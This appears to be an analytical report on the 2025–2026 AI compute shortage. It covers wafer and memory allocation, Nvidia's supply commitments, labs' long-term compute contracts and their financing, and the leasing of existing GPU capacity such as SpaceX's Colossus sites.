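Google's planned TPU production began to rise sharply in early July 2025 or soon after. It rose several times within about six weeks, so suddenly that Google had to explain to TSMC why it needed the wafers. Much of the increase was for Anthropic. The two main people on Anthropic's compute team had come from Google, and in Patel's account they saw that TPUs were undervalued and negotiated a deal before Google's leadership noticed. Anthropic was to get about a million of the latest TPUs. Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's own frontier lab, thought the sale was insane, but the cloud business and senior executives wanted it.

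Google's image generator, Nano Banana, and its Gemini 3 model then brought in many new users. Annualized revenue from Gemini went from almost nothing for most of 2025 to $5 billion in the fourth quarter, and Google's leaders began saying the company had to double its compute about every six months. They asked TSMC for more wafers, but apart from a small extra amount, TSMC was sold out for 2026 and wanted to discuss 2027 instead.

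If Patel is right, by winter Google could no longer buy the supply that TSMC had given it in the summer. Google ended up with many Nvidia chips in its data centers where it would have preferred TPUs.

Anthropic's TPU deal is public, but the timing of Google's requests and TSMC's answer are hard to check. Google may also have understood the tradeoff better than Patel suggests. Selling TPUs brings in revenue and gives TSMC a reason to take the product seriously, and in mid-2025 Google could not know how popular Gemini 3 would be. The sale may therefore have been a reasonable decision, even though it turned out badly for DeepMind.

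Anthropic, meanwhile, never had to join TSMC's queue. It got its chips through Google's allocation.

### Memory: higher prices and longer contracts

Memory makers raise prices more than TSMC does when supply is short, but they are also committing much of their output years ahead. A *long-term agreement* fixes the volume a customer will buy over several years, and sometimes the price, often with partial payment in advance. This shifts the risk of a bust from the supplier to the customer. Memory makers value that protection highly when deciding whether to build a fab, given their losses in 2023.

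Nvidia's accounts suggest how far ahead these agreements go. In late July 2026 it had promised its suppliers $279 billion, which 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, attributed mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows $92 billion due by January 2027, $87 billion in the following twelve months, $88 billion in the year after that and only $12 billion later. This pattern fits the three-year memory deals Nvidia was negotiating in March. By November some of its supply agreements ran to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

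A contract for volume doesn't necessarily protect the buyer from price increases. Nvidia, the largest customer, knew it would get its memory chips but was still paying more for them. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would be even higher in 2027. Nvidia lowered its gross margin forecast for the quarter ending in January from 75% to 71–72%.

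These contracts leave less memory for later buyers to compete for. A memory maker can still switch lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but if it has promised that HBM to Nvidia, Nvidia's rivals get none of the added supply.

### Nvidia as a buyer

Nvidia's total supply commitments have grown much faster than its sales. They were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to a copy of its filing on Boardroom Alpha, and $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. The latest figure is $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

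| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Revenue in the quarter | Commitments ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion | $57 billion | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | $95 billion | $68 billion | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $82 billion | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $116 billion | 3.4 |

The largest jump came between April and July, when Nvidia's total supply commitments rose by $160 billion, mostly for memory, according to the company's accounts. Some press reports gave that figure as its memory commitments alone.

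Nvidia's revenue is much larger than its spending on supplies, because about three-quarters of revenue is gross profit. The goods it sold in the October quarter cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of supplies, but it will run out sooner if Nvidia grows as planned and memory prices keep rising.

Tom's Hardware argued in *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* that this buying effectively denies rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other suppliers. The effect is probably strongest in memory, where most of the July increase went. A competitor looking for HBM faces much the same problem whether Nvidia means to shut rivals out or just to supply its own customers. The strategy is also risky because Nvidia must pay for the parts even if demand falls. Its founder, Jensen Huang, had apparently begun to question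 whether it was sustainable before he resigned as chief executive in November. The supply agreements remained in place after he resigned. Kress, now also interim chief executive, said that suppliers fully backed the company, and TSMC's leaders visited its offices that week.

### Nvidia as a seller

Nvidia is short of supply too. In August it forecast that its revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, which roughly matches calendar 2027, although its customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double. If both forecasts are taken literally, Nvidia could fill about 85% of what customers wanted (1.7 ÷ 2.0). By November it had raised its forecast to 75%. It expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028.

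Like TSMC, Nvidia seems to be charging less than it could. Even with price increases planned for early 2027, it expected a gross margin of 72–73% for the year, down from 75%. If it were auctioning its chips in a shortage, it would not expect its margin to fall.

Nvidia also chooses its customers, and it spreads its chips widely. In the quarter ending in July, hyperscalers provided 55% of its data-center revenue. The other 45% came from neoclouds, companies and governments, and was growing faster. Nvidia expected the neoclouds to grow from about 3 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 GW at the end of 2026, an increase equal to a sixth of what the whole world is adding. The neoclouds include CoreWeave and Nebius, but also Firebird in Armenia, Yotta in India and Cassava in Africa.

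In the March interview, Dwarkesh Patel argued that Nvidia does this on purpose so that no one customer controls all the compute. Nvidia describes itself as a neutral partner that owns no cloud, and says a national government will give a local company land and power that it would never give a foreign hyperscaler. Both explanations can be true. Unlike Yotta, Google and Amazon design chips that compete with Nvidia's, so Nvidia strengthens its position by having more customers like Yotta.

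Nvidia probably helps rich labs when it allocates chips to neoclouds instead of hyperscalers such as Google. A hyperscaler can keep the chips for its own products, but a neocloud's business is renting them out, so labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic can bid for them. The chips that Nvidia rationed are then allocated more by price, and the neocloud can collect the scarcity premium that Nvidia gave up.

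Nvidia has begun guaranteeing part of some neoclouds' income so that they can serve many smaller customers instead of committing all their capacity to one. This leaves less for a lab that wants an entire site. The largest customers have also booked supply years ahead. Amazon is taking 2 million GPUs between the summer of 2026 and mid-2028, and OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 GW.

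### Exaggerated orders and last year's volumes

Nvidia's estimate that customers want twice as much in 2027 may be too high, because customers who expect a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang described this "rationing game" in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), a study of why orders fluctuate more than sales.

Suppose a foundry can make 100 wafers. Customer A needs 80 and customer B needs 60, and the foundry divides its output in proportion to orders. If both order what they need, A gets 57 and B gets 43. If B orders 120 instead, it gets all 60 it needs, and A gets only 40. A's obvious response is to double its order to 160. The split then returns to 57 and 43, but the foundry has orders for 280 wafers when the real need is 140. If the foundry builds a factory to meet those orders, half of them will disappear when the factory opens.

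Cachon and Lariviere, in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), compared rules of this kind. One rule gives every customer an equal share, lets those who want less take only what they ordered, and divides the remainder equally among the others. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, because a customer that already wants more than its share gains nothing by ordering even more. But big customers get no more than much smaller ones, and no foundry would want to treat Nvidia that way. Cachon and Lariviere also found that a rule that gives customers an incentive to exaggerate can lead the supplier to build more capacity than a rule without that incentive, which might be a good thing in a shortage.

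TSMC's binding orders attack the problem differently, by making exaggeration expensive. Let *w* be the price of a wafer, *v* its value to the customer and *r* what the customer could recover from one it didn't need. Let *q* be the probability of a shortage, *f* the fraction of all orders that the foundry could then fill, and *s* the customer's share of orders. In a shortage, ordering one more wafer brings *f*(1 − *s*) extra wafers, by the same reasoning as for the spending shares earlier. Ordering beyond its real need then pays if

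q · f · (1 − s) · (v − w) > (1 − q) · (w − r)

If customers can cancel freely, the right-hand side is zero and any chance of a shortage is enough to make them exaggerate. With binding orders, whether they should exaggerate depends on how valuable the wafers are to them. If *f* = 0.6, *s* = 0.3 and the recovery value is half the price, a customer that values a wafer at three times its price should exaggerate if it thinks a shortage is more than 37% likely. The threshold rises to 70% for a customer that values a wafer at one and a half times its price.

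Binding orders therefore work partly like a market price, because the customer who expects to earn the most from the chips is willing to risk the most and gets more of them. A lab with high revenue per chip has an advantage if it or its chip supplier takes that risk before the shortage is obvious. TSMC's new premium for late additions has a similar effect, since a customer who orders too little at first pays 10–15% more for the rest.

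Lee and colleagues suggested dividing scarce goods by past sales instead of current orders, because a customer cannot exaggerate what it has already bought. Carmakers have long done this with their dealers, who call it "turn-and-earn". In *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (1999), Cachon and Lariviere showed that this method leads dealers to sell more in slow periods to protect their future allocation, which benefits the manufacturer at the dealers' expense.

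Turn-and-earn is a serious obstacle for a newcomer. A supplier might base 80% of each customer's share on its share the year before and 20% on its share of current orders. A customer that used to buy 10% of the output and now places 40% of all orders would then get 16% in the first year, 21% in the second and 25% in the third. It would take a little over three years to get halfway from 10% to 40%. A lab whose revenue grows tenfold in a year would spend most of that time with far less supply than it could afford.

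No supplier has published such a formula, and these models are better suited to many small retailers than to a few giant firms that negotiate directly. But TSMC's preference for established products and Nvidia's habit of keeping many customers supplied would both have a similar effect.

### Getting a place in the queue

A lab with cash but no chip allocation can always rent from a company that has one, and most such labs do. The lab then pays the market rent and depends on a company that may want the chips for itself. It could instead get its own allocation, and OpenAI has gone furthest in trying to do this.

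**Custom chips.** In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans to deploy 10 GW of accelerators designed by OpenAI, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. They had been working together for about 18 months. Anthropic was also designing its own chip by August 2026, according to an analyst on Nvidia's earnings call.

A custom chip saves a lab money, even after it pays Broadcom a healthy margin, because Nvidia takes in about $40 billion for each gigawatt of Rubin systems and keeps well over half as gross profit. The effect on supply is less clear, since the chip still needs wafers from TSMC and memory from the same three companies. OpenAI gains access to Broadcom's allocation in addition to Nvidia's, but Broadcom was short of wafers in December 2026, and any wafers it uses for OpenAI can't go to Google's TPUs. Design also takes years, so a lab that starts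 during a shortage may get its first chips after the shortage has ended.

**Direct memory agreements.** In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. At 170,000 memory wafers per gigawatt, that would be enough for about 64 GW of Rubin chips a year, more than twice what the world is adding in 2026. OpenAI is very unlikely to have expected to use that much soon. A letter of intent usually commits neither side to a purchase, and the rationing game predicts that customers will overstate their needs when they risk little by doing so.

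A smaller, binding memory contract could still be very valuable, because TSMC checks who holds the memory before it allocates wafers. A lab that had secured its own HBM could bring it to Broadcom or AMD and help them get more processors made.

When every chip supplier imposes a quota, a lab can still get more compute by adding another supplier. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy 6 GW of AMD's chips over several years, and in return can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as it deploys them. Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A lab has to adapt its software to each kind of chip, which is easier for a large lab than a small one.

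Nvidia has an interest in limiting its customers' use of rival hardware. It backed a 4.25 GW site in Ohio for OpenAI in return for an agreement that the site will run only Nvidia hardware, with limited exceptions.

OpenAI's plans with Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD total 28 GW by about 2030. OpenAI may be ordering some of that as insurance because it doubts that all three suppliers will deliver. If they all did, OpenAI would have to pay for every order it could not cancel.

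All three routes mostly move chips between customers, which can give one lab more compute and its rivals less. To increase the total supply, a lab would have to bring in a different foundry. Samsung makes advanced chips, and *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Japanese newcomer Rapidus hopes to undercut both Samsung and TSMC on 2nm prices. An early Rapidus customer would have a much shorter wait, but would have to take on a new design effort and rely on an unproven process.

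## Multi-year compute contracts and the loans behind them

A lab that wants another gigawatt in 2028 usually has to sign for it in 2026 or 2027, before anyone has finished the building or made the chips. The typical contract is a five-year lease on *take-or-pay* terms, under which the lab owes the rent whether or not it uses the capacity. The builder borrows against the signed lease, so the lab needs little cash at this stage, but lenders have to believe that the lab's revenue will cover the rent several years later.

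High current revenue, rich investors and a supplier that guarantees the rent all make it easier to believe that the rent will be paid. A lab can therefore sign for far more compute than its current income would cover, if it is willing to risk being wrong about its future income.

### What Anthropic has signed

The most detailed public record of such contracts is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before a planned public share sale. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported commitments of at least $475 billion for cloud compute, much of which Anthropic must pay for regardless of use. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that contracts worth about $417 billion start in 2026 or 2027 and run for one to 20 years. Another $125–150 billion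 of capacity starts between 2028 and 2031.

Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute, total $900.9 billion, according to an amended November filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. About half of the total falls due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story, described Anthropic's deals with its six main partners as largely impossible to cancel. An exception is the lease on SpaceX's chips, which either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

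Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine, so it took in about $17 billion in the third quarter. A year at that pace would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due, so its revenue has to keep growing to pay for what it has already ordered.

Anthropic's customers have promised it much less. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reported that, as of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has been offering discounts to business customers who accept multi-year minimum payments, which shifts a little of its risk to them.

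### OpenAI signed early and Anthropic held back

OpenAI signed very large contracts in 2025 before it had the money to pay for them. In the March interview, Dylan Patel said the vast majority of OpenAI's compute was on five-year deals. OpenAI signed with many companies, including CoreWeave, Oracle, Nscale and a SoftBank energy business that had never built a data center.

This nearly backfired. According to Patel, suppliers refused to sign new deals for about four months because OpenAI couldn't show that it would be able to pay. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell in the second half of 2025 as investors began to doubt OpenAI's ability to pay them. Suppliers were willing to sign again after OpenAI raised $110 billion.

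Anthropic deliberately signed for less compute than it thought it could use. Dario Amodei explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that if Anthropic signed for the $1 trillion of compute a year that tenfold growth would justify, it would go bankrupt if its revenue were only $800 billion, and no hedge could prevent that. The same would happen if growth was fivefold or came a year late. Amodei said that Anthropic had bought enough compute for "pretty strong upside worlds", but not for another full year of tenfold growth. He suspected that some competitors had not worked through these numbers.

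Two months earlier, at the DealBook Summit, he had said more specifically that Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand fell short, EconoTimes reported.

Dwarkesh Patel thought this caution contradicted Amodei's other forecasts. Amodei expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, and such a system should earn trillions of dollars. Amodei replied that a company could be right about the technology and still go bankrupt if it was wrong about the date by one year. He also asked whether a lab would gain much more from spending $1 trillion a year on compute than from spending $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei granted some gain, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

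Amodei's reasoning works well for a lab that cares about its own profits and survival. A lab that cares about its position relative to a rival also has to consider how much compute the rival has ordered and whether the rival will survive. A lab that orders cautiously falls behind if demand turns out high, but may be the only one left if demand turns out low.

By March, Dylan Patel thought Anthropic had made a bad mistake by holding back on compute. It had to turn to providers it would once have considered too unreliable, pay more for last-minute capacity, and share revenue with cloud companies that served its models on their own chips. But he still expected it to reach five or six gigawatts by the end of the year, only slightly less than OpenAI. Holding back seems to have hurt Anthropic's finances more than its supply of compute. Anthropic was also lucky that its revenue took off first and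 few other buyers were competing for the late capacity. A lab that runs short at the same time as its rivals may find it harder to catch up.

### How much compute to order

Economists call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let *c* be the yearly rent on a gigawatt and *r* the revenue it brings in if customers want it. Let *F(Q)* be the probability that demand turns out to be below *Q* gigawatts. Suppose for now that a lab can't resell compute it doesn't need. Ordering one more gigawatt then costs *c* for certain and brings in *r* with probability 1 − *F(Q)*. The lab should keep ordering until the two are equal:

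r · (1 − F(Q)) = c, so F(Q) = (r − c) / r

The right-hand side is the gross margin. A lab with a 40% margin should order enough compute to meet the 40th percentile of its demand forecast, which is less than it expects to need. If $13 of compute earns $50, as Anthropic's did at its peak, the margin is 74% and the lab should order up to the 74th percentile, because at high margins a lab loses more money by running short than by having too much.

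The 74% margin applies only to compute that serves customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on all its compute, including research, which left a margin of 52%. A lab that always orders research compute in proportion to the compute that serves customers should use the 52% figure.

If the lab can rent out a spare gigawatt for *s*, it loses only *c* − *s* on each one it doesn't need, and the rule becomes

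F(Q) = (r − c) / (r − s)

When spare compute fetches half the original rent, the right order rises from the 40th percentile to the 57th at the lower margin, and from the 74th to the 85th at the higher one. If *s* reaches *c*, ordering too much costs nothing, and the lab should take whatever suppliers will sell it. However, *s* is the price the lab would get when its own demand is weak. Demand for AI would probably be weak elsewhere then too, and other labs would also be trying to rent out chips.

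A lab can also use spare compute for research. Amodei said on the podcast that when fewer customers come than expected, the company loses money but trains stronger models. Unsold compute therefore has some value, which is a reason to order more. But research doesn't bring in money in time to pay this year's compute bills, so it offers little protection against bankruptcy.

The formula treats a dollar lost as no worse than a dollar of missed profit, but a lab that goes bankrupt also loses all its future profits. One way to account for this is to require that the lab can still pay its bills in a bad year. As an illustration, suppose the lab's median forecast is that customers will want 5 GW in two years, with a 10% chance that they will want 2 GW or less. The forecast follows a lognormal curve, which is skewed toward high outcomes, and rent is $13 billion per gigawatt.

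| Rule for ordering | 40% margin | 74% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected profit, no resale | 4.2 GW (40th percentile) | 7.9 GW (74th) |
| Highest expected profit, resale at half the rent | 5.7 GW (57th) | 10.5 GW (85th) |
| No resale, able to pay the rent if demand is only 2 GW | 3.3 GW (29th) | 7.7 GW (73rd) |
| No resale, able to pay the rent and $15 billion of other costs if demand is only 2 GW | 2.2 GW (12th) | 6.5 GW (65th) |

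With the lower margin, fear of bankruptcy cuts the order roughly in half, to about the level that Amodei's rule suggests. With the higher margin, this fear matters much less, because customers using 2 GW would bring in $100 billion, enough to pay for several idle gigawatts as well. An equally cautious lab can therefore order three times as much.

Rising margins may explain why Anthropic's commitments grew so quickly after February. In March, Dylan Patel estimated that $60 billion of new revenue would need about $40 billion of compute, which implies a margin of only 33%. By August, his figures were $50 of revenue for every $10–15 of compute, a margin of 70–80%. Anthropic's management could therefore have signed for several times as much compute without changing its attitude to risk.

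The larger order is safe only if the margin lasts. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to cut prices, and competition strong enough to take its customers would probably force prices down too. If a lab had ordered 6.5 GW and its margin then fell back to 40% while demand stayed at 2 GW, it would owe $85 billion in rent but have only $43 billion in revenue. Under a take-or-pay lease, it would owe that rent for years.

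### What it costs to sign late

H100 rental prices show how much a lab can save by committing early. Dylan Patel estimates that providing an H100 costs a cloud company about $1.40 an hour over five years, including the building, network and staff. Under contracts from around 2024, customers paid $1.90–2.00 an hour, or 36–43% above cost. By early 2026, some labs were paying up to $2.40, or 71% above cost, to rent two-year-old chips for another two or three years. The same budget rents about a quarter more H100s at $1.90 than at $2.40.

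The labs that signed early took a risk. Nvidia was tripling or quadrupling performance every two years while raising prices much less, so skeptics expected an H100 to rent for about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. A lab with a five-year contract at $2 an hour would then have paid two or three times the market rate. Rental prices didn't fall that far because factories could not make enough of the new chips and better models let each old chip earn more.

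Late buyers of new chips pay more as well. 22V Research (2026) estimated that Anthropic's recent deals with Nscale and Lambda for Nvidia's Rubin chips cost about $16 million per megawatt per year, just above the $10–15 million that Patel describes as usual.

The owner of the chips cannot raise the rent until the contract ends. More than 98% of CoreWeave's compute is on contracts longer than three years, according to Patel, so its early customers keep most of the benefit when prices rise. But a lab that is growing quickly has to rent most of its compute at the new price. Suppose a lab has 2 GW at $10 billion a gigawatt and has to pay $15 billion for any more:

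| Total compute | Average yearly rent per GW | Below a rival paying $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | $10.0 billion | 33% |
| 6 GW | $13.3 billion | 11% |
| 18 GW | $14.4 billion | 4% |

The lab still saves $10 billion a year on its old contracts, but that money would rent only another two-thirds of a gigawatt at the new price. At the rate labs are growing, a cheap contract is worth little after two years. Signing the next, larger contract early matters more, because it can determine whether the lab gets the chips at all.

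### How lenders financed Anthropic's TPUs

Epoch AI's August case study shows what lenders require before they fund such a contract. The $34.5 billion for Anthropic's TPUs came from funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks. They lent it to AI XPV Platform, the company that leases the racks to Anthropic. The debt has three layers, or tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing |
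|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The A1 and A2 lenders get paid before the B lenders if money runs short. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom then covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B lenders rely on Anthropic's payments and whatever the racks sell for.

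The B tranche pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2. Some of that difference compensates lenders for being repaid later, so Broadcom's backing could lower A2's interest rate by at most 2.75 points. On $24 billion, that would save at most $660 million a year, a small part of the $10–15 billion that a gigawatt rents for. The guarantee probably did more to increase the amount Anthropic could raise than to lower the interest rate. Lenders provided $30 billion with the guarantee and $4.5 billion without it.

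Repaying $34.5 billion in equal amounts over five years, at an average interest rate of about 6%, would take about $8.2 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year when it announced the program, so the lenders were counting on growth. To limit their risk, they release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment they could seize. Broadcom's possible loss also rises as the racks arrive, then falls as Anthropic pays.

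The buildings have separate loans, one set for each of the five sites:

| Site | Developer | Computing capacity | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
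| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings and bears the cost if construction goes wrong. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each building opens, under a ten-year lease that it can extend twice, by five years each time. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment toward the debt. In return, Google received the right to buy TeraWulf shares.

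The Lake Mariner debt still pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2-rated debt on the chips. Epoch AI suggested that lenders were worried about construction delays and the limits on Google's support. The building lease also lasts twice as long as the chip lease. Whoever holds the building lease in the early 2030s will need new chips, or a new tenant, to keep paying the rent.

### Suppliers that guarantee, lend and invest

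Broadcom also lends to Anthropic more directly. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent on chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The 9% interest compounds instead of being payable in cash, so if Anthropic deferred $10 billion of rent and repaid it after five years, it would owe $15.4 billion. This is more expensive than even the B tranche, but it lets Anthropic use chips for years before its revenue has to cover them.

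Nvidia does something similar for its customers on a larger scale. Jon Peddie Research reported that Nvidia guarantees up to $3.5 billion of lease obligations for some cloud partners' data centers. Its guarantee for OpenAI's 4.25 GW site in Ohio is capped at $105 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. SB Energy will own the site and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. The guarantee covers the cost of the data center, its power and its transmission lines.

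The cap on Nvidia's guarantee works out to about $25 billion per gigawatt, well above the $14 billion that Epoch AI's database allows for everything except computing hardware. Nvidia is therefore guaranteeing most of what the site could cost before any chips go in. Nvidia takes in $40 billion per gigawatt for Rubin systems, so filling the site with them would bring in about $170 billion. Nvidia collects that revenue if OpenAI succeeds, and may never have to pay anything on the guarantee, but if OpenAI fails, Nvidia could lose the chip sales and also have to pay out on the site.

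Nvidia is also giving its customers longer to pay. Tunguz calculated that customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter ending in July, up from 45, and that Nvidia held $101 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips. In August, Nvidia announced financing partnerships with investment firms including Brookfield and Apollo. INDmoney described these as a $500 billion platform to be funded mostly by Wall Street.

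Other deals combine chips with shares, such as the one that offers OpenAI up to 160 million AMD shares for deploying 6 GW of AMD's chips. If OpenAI pays almost nothing for the shares, the full award is worth $16 billion for every $100 of AMD's share price. Computing hardware for 6 GW costs about $180 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, so each $100 of share price gives OpenAI a discount of about 9%. The discount grows if investors think the deal is good for AMD and bid up its shares.

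In its deal with Anthropic, AMD receives shares in the lab instead of giving it AMD shares. AMD will invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic will deploy 2 GW of AMD's chips, starting with 1 GW in the first half of 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic*). The investment would cover about 8% of the hardware cost, and Anthropic gets cash without waiting for AMD's shares to rise.

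Amazon and Google have attached conditions to their funding for Anthropic. Amazon's credit facility becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, Rijo reported. If Anthropic misses one of those targets, it could also lose that funding for future compute.

### Whether money is the limit

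Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders backed Anthropic while its revenue was still small, and by May its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, so larger loans should be easier to get. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the TPU deal as the first in a series that could finance more than 20 GW through 2028 for Anthropic and OpenAI.

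In the August interview, Dylan Patel said that "the world is capital constrained", meaning that the labs' revenue in 2027 would fall far short of the roughly $2 trillion he expected the whole supply chain to invest that year. Epoch AI's case study covers $50 billion, about 2.5% of that sum. Even if one promising lab can raise that much, it doesn't follow that every lab, cloud company and chipmaker can raise what it wants in the same year.

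Labs may run out of guarantors before they run out of lenders. Backing a little over a gigawatt takes up to $29 billion in guarantees, so backing 20 GW on the same terms would expose Broadcom to losses of well over $500 billion. Lenders may ask for less support as the labs build a record of paying, and older guarantees shrink as labs repay. But the companies best placed to give new guarantees, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, all earn much of their money from the AI boom. A slump that stopped labs from paying rent would also cut the guarantors' income just as lenders called in the guarantees.

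Investors can also change their minds about financing labs. Epoch AI asked whether labs can borrow now, but OpenAI went four months without new contracts, which suggests that their ability to borrow can change quickly.

For late 2026, Epoch AI's conclusion still seems right for the leading labs. Wafers and memory are scarce even for buyers with plenty of money, and no amount of credit would produce many more within a year. Finance has a larger effect on who controls the compute and what it costs than on how much of it there is. A neocloud that must find a tenant before it can borrow can't hold out for the highest price. Patel therefore expected most compute to keep renting for less than $20 billion per gigawatt through 2027, even if labs could earn several times as much from it.

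Current revenue would matter more if credit became scarce. In 2025 Anthropic could order a gigawatt of compute based on a forecast and Broadcom's guarantee, but lenders in a tighter market would want income that already covered the rent. A lab with a large revenue lead could then keep signing leases after its rivals had to stop, and could take over sites from tenants that defaulted. It would have that advantage only if its revenue were not already committed to earlier leases, and the labs with the most revenue have also signed some of the largest ones.

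## Outbidding other users for existing and newly built chips

A lab that can't wait for new factories can still add compute by taking over chips that someone else is using or has just installed. The world's total doesn't change, so some other user gets less.

### Where the chips come from

Expired leases are the most obvious source of compute, but a small one. The world's stock of AI compute has been tripling each year, so the compute running three years ago equals about 4% (1/27) of today's total. Even if one lab rented all of it at once, it would still need new chips to keep growing.

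Capacity that a company built before finding a customer is more useful, because it is new and often comes in large blocks. A neocloud needs a tenant before it can borrow, but an owner that paid for the chips itself can wait until they are running and then offer them to a lab that needs them this month. In the August interview, Dylan Patel said SpaceX and Meta were in this position and could charge $25–50 million or more per megawatt per year, when ordinary contracts cost $10–15 million.

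Labs with few customers also rent out chips. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its Colossus 1 data center in 2024 to train its Grok models. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted an estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. xAI had more chips than its users needed, while Anthropic had too few.

A lab can also gain compute without renting it. Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure sell access to the labs' models, run them on their own chips and keep part of the revenue. Suppose a megawatt running a lab's model brings in $40 million a year and the cloud provider keeps 40%, or $16 million. That is slightly more than the usual rent, so the provider has a reason to move chips from other customers to that model. The lab gets $24 million without signing a lease, but it can't use those chips for research. Epoch AI estimates that including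 chips used this way would raise the compute totals for OpenAI and Anthropic by about a quarter each.

### How much compute the frontier labs don't use

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts an upper limit on what the labs could bid away. Its estimates for the end of 2025 leave out the chips on which clouds serve the labs' models:

| User | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's operating compute |
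|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab | about 2.4 million | about 15% |
| Everyone else | about 10 million | over 60% |

The total of 16 million assumes that chips start working about three months after their sale. If the delay is six months, the total falls to about 12 million and the labs' shares rise by a third. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because Epoch AI guessed that each lab uses about half of the compute its parent company owns. Even so, the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

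The remainder includes smaller AI developers, open models that anyone can run, image and video generators, and the recommender systems that choose posts and ads on social media. OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb it quickly. If they started with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's total tripled, their share would grow by a third each year, reaching 47% after three years and 84% after five.

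### SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google

SpaceX signed its first agreements with Anthropic on May 3, 2026. Three days later, Anthropic announced an agreement for all of Colossus 1, which had more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. By June the agreements also covered part of Colossus II, bringing the total to about 325,000 GPUs. SpaceX kept some of the newer site for itself and said in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 there (quoted in Willison, 2026).

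Google signed a deal with SpaceX on June 5 for about 110,000 GPUs. It called this bridge capacity to meet demand for its Gemini Enterprise product, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. If SpaceX didn't deliver the chips by September 30, Google could cancel after a one-month grace period, or take fewer chips and pay less.

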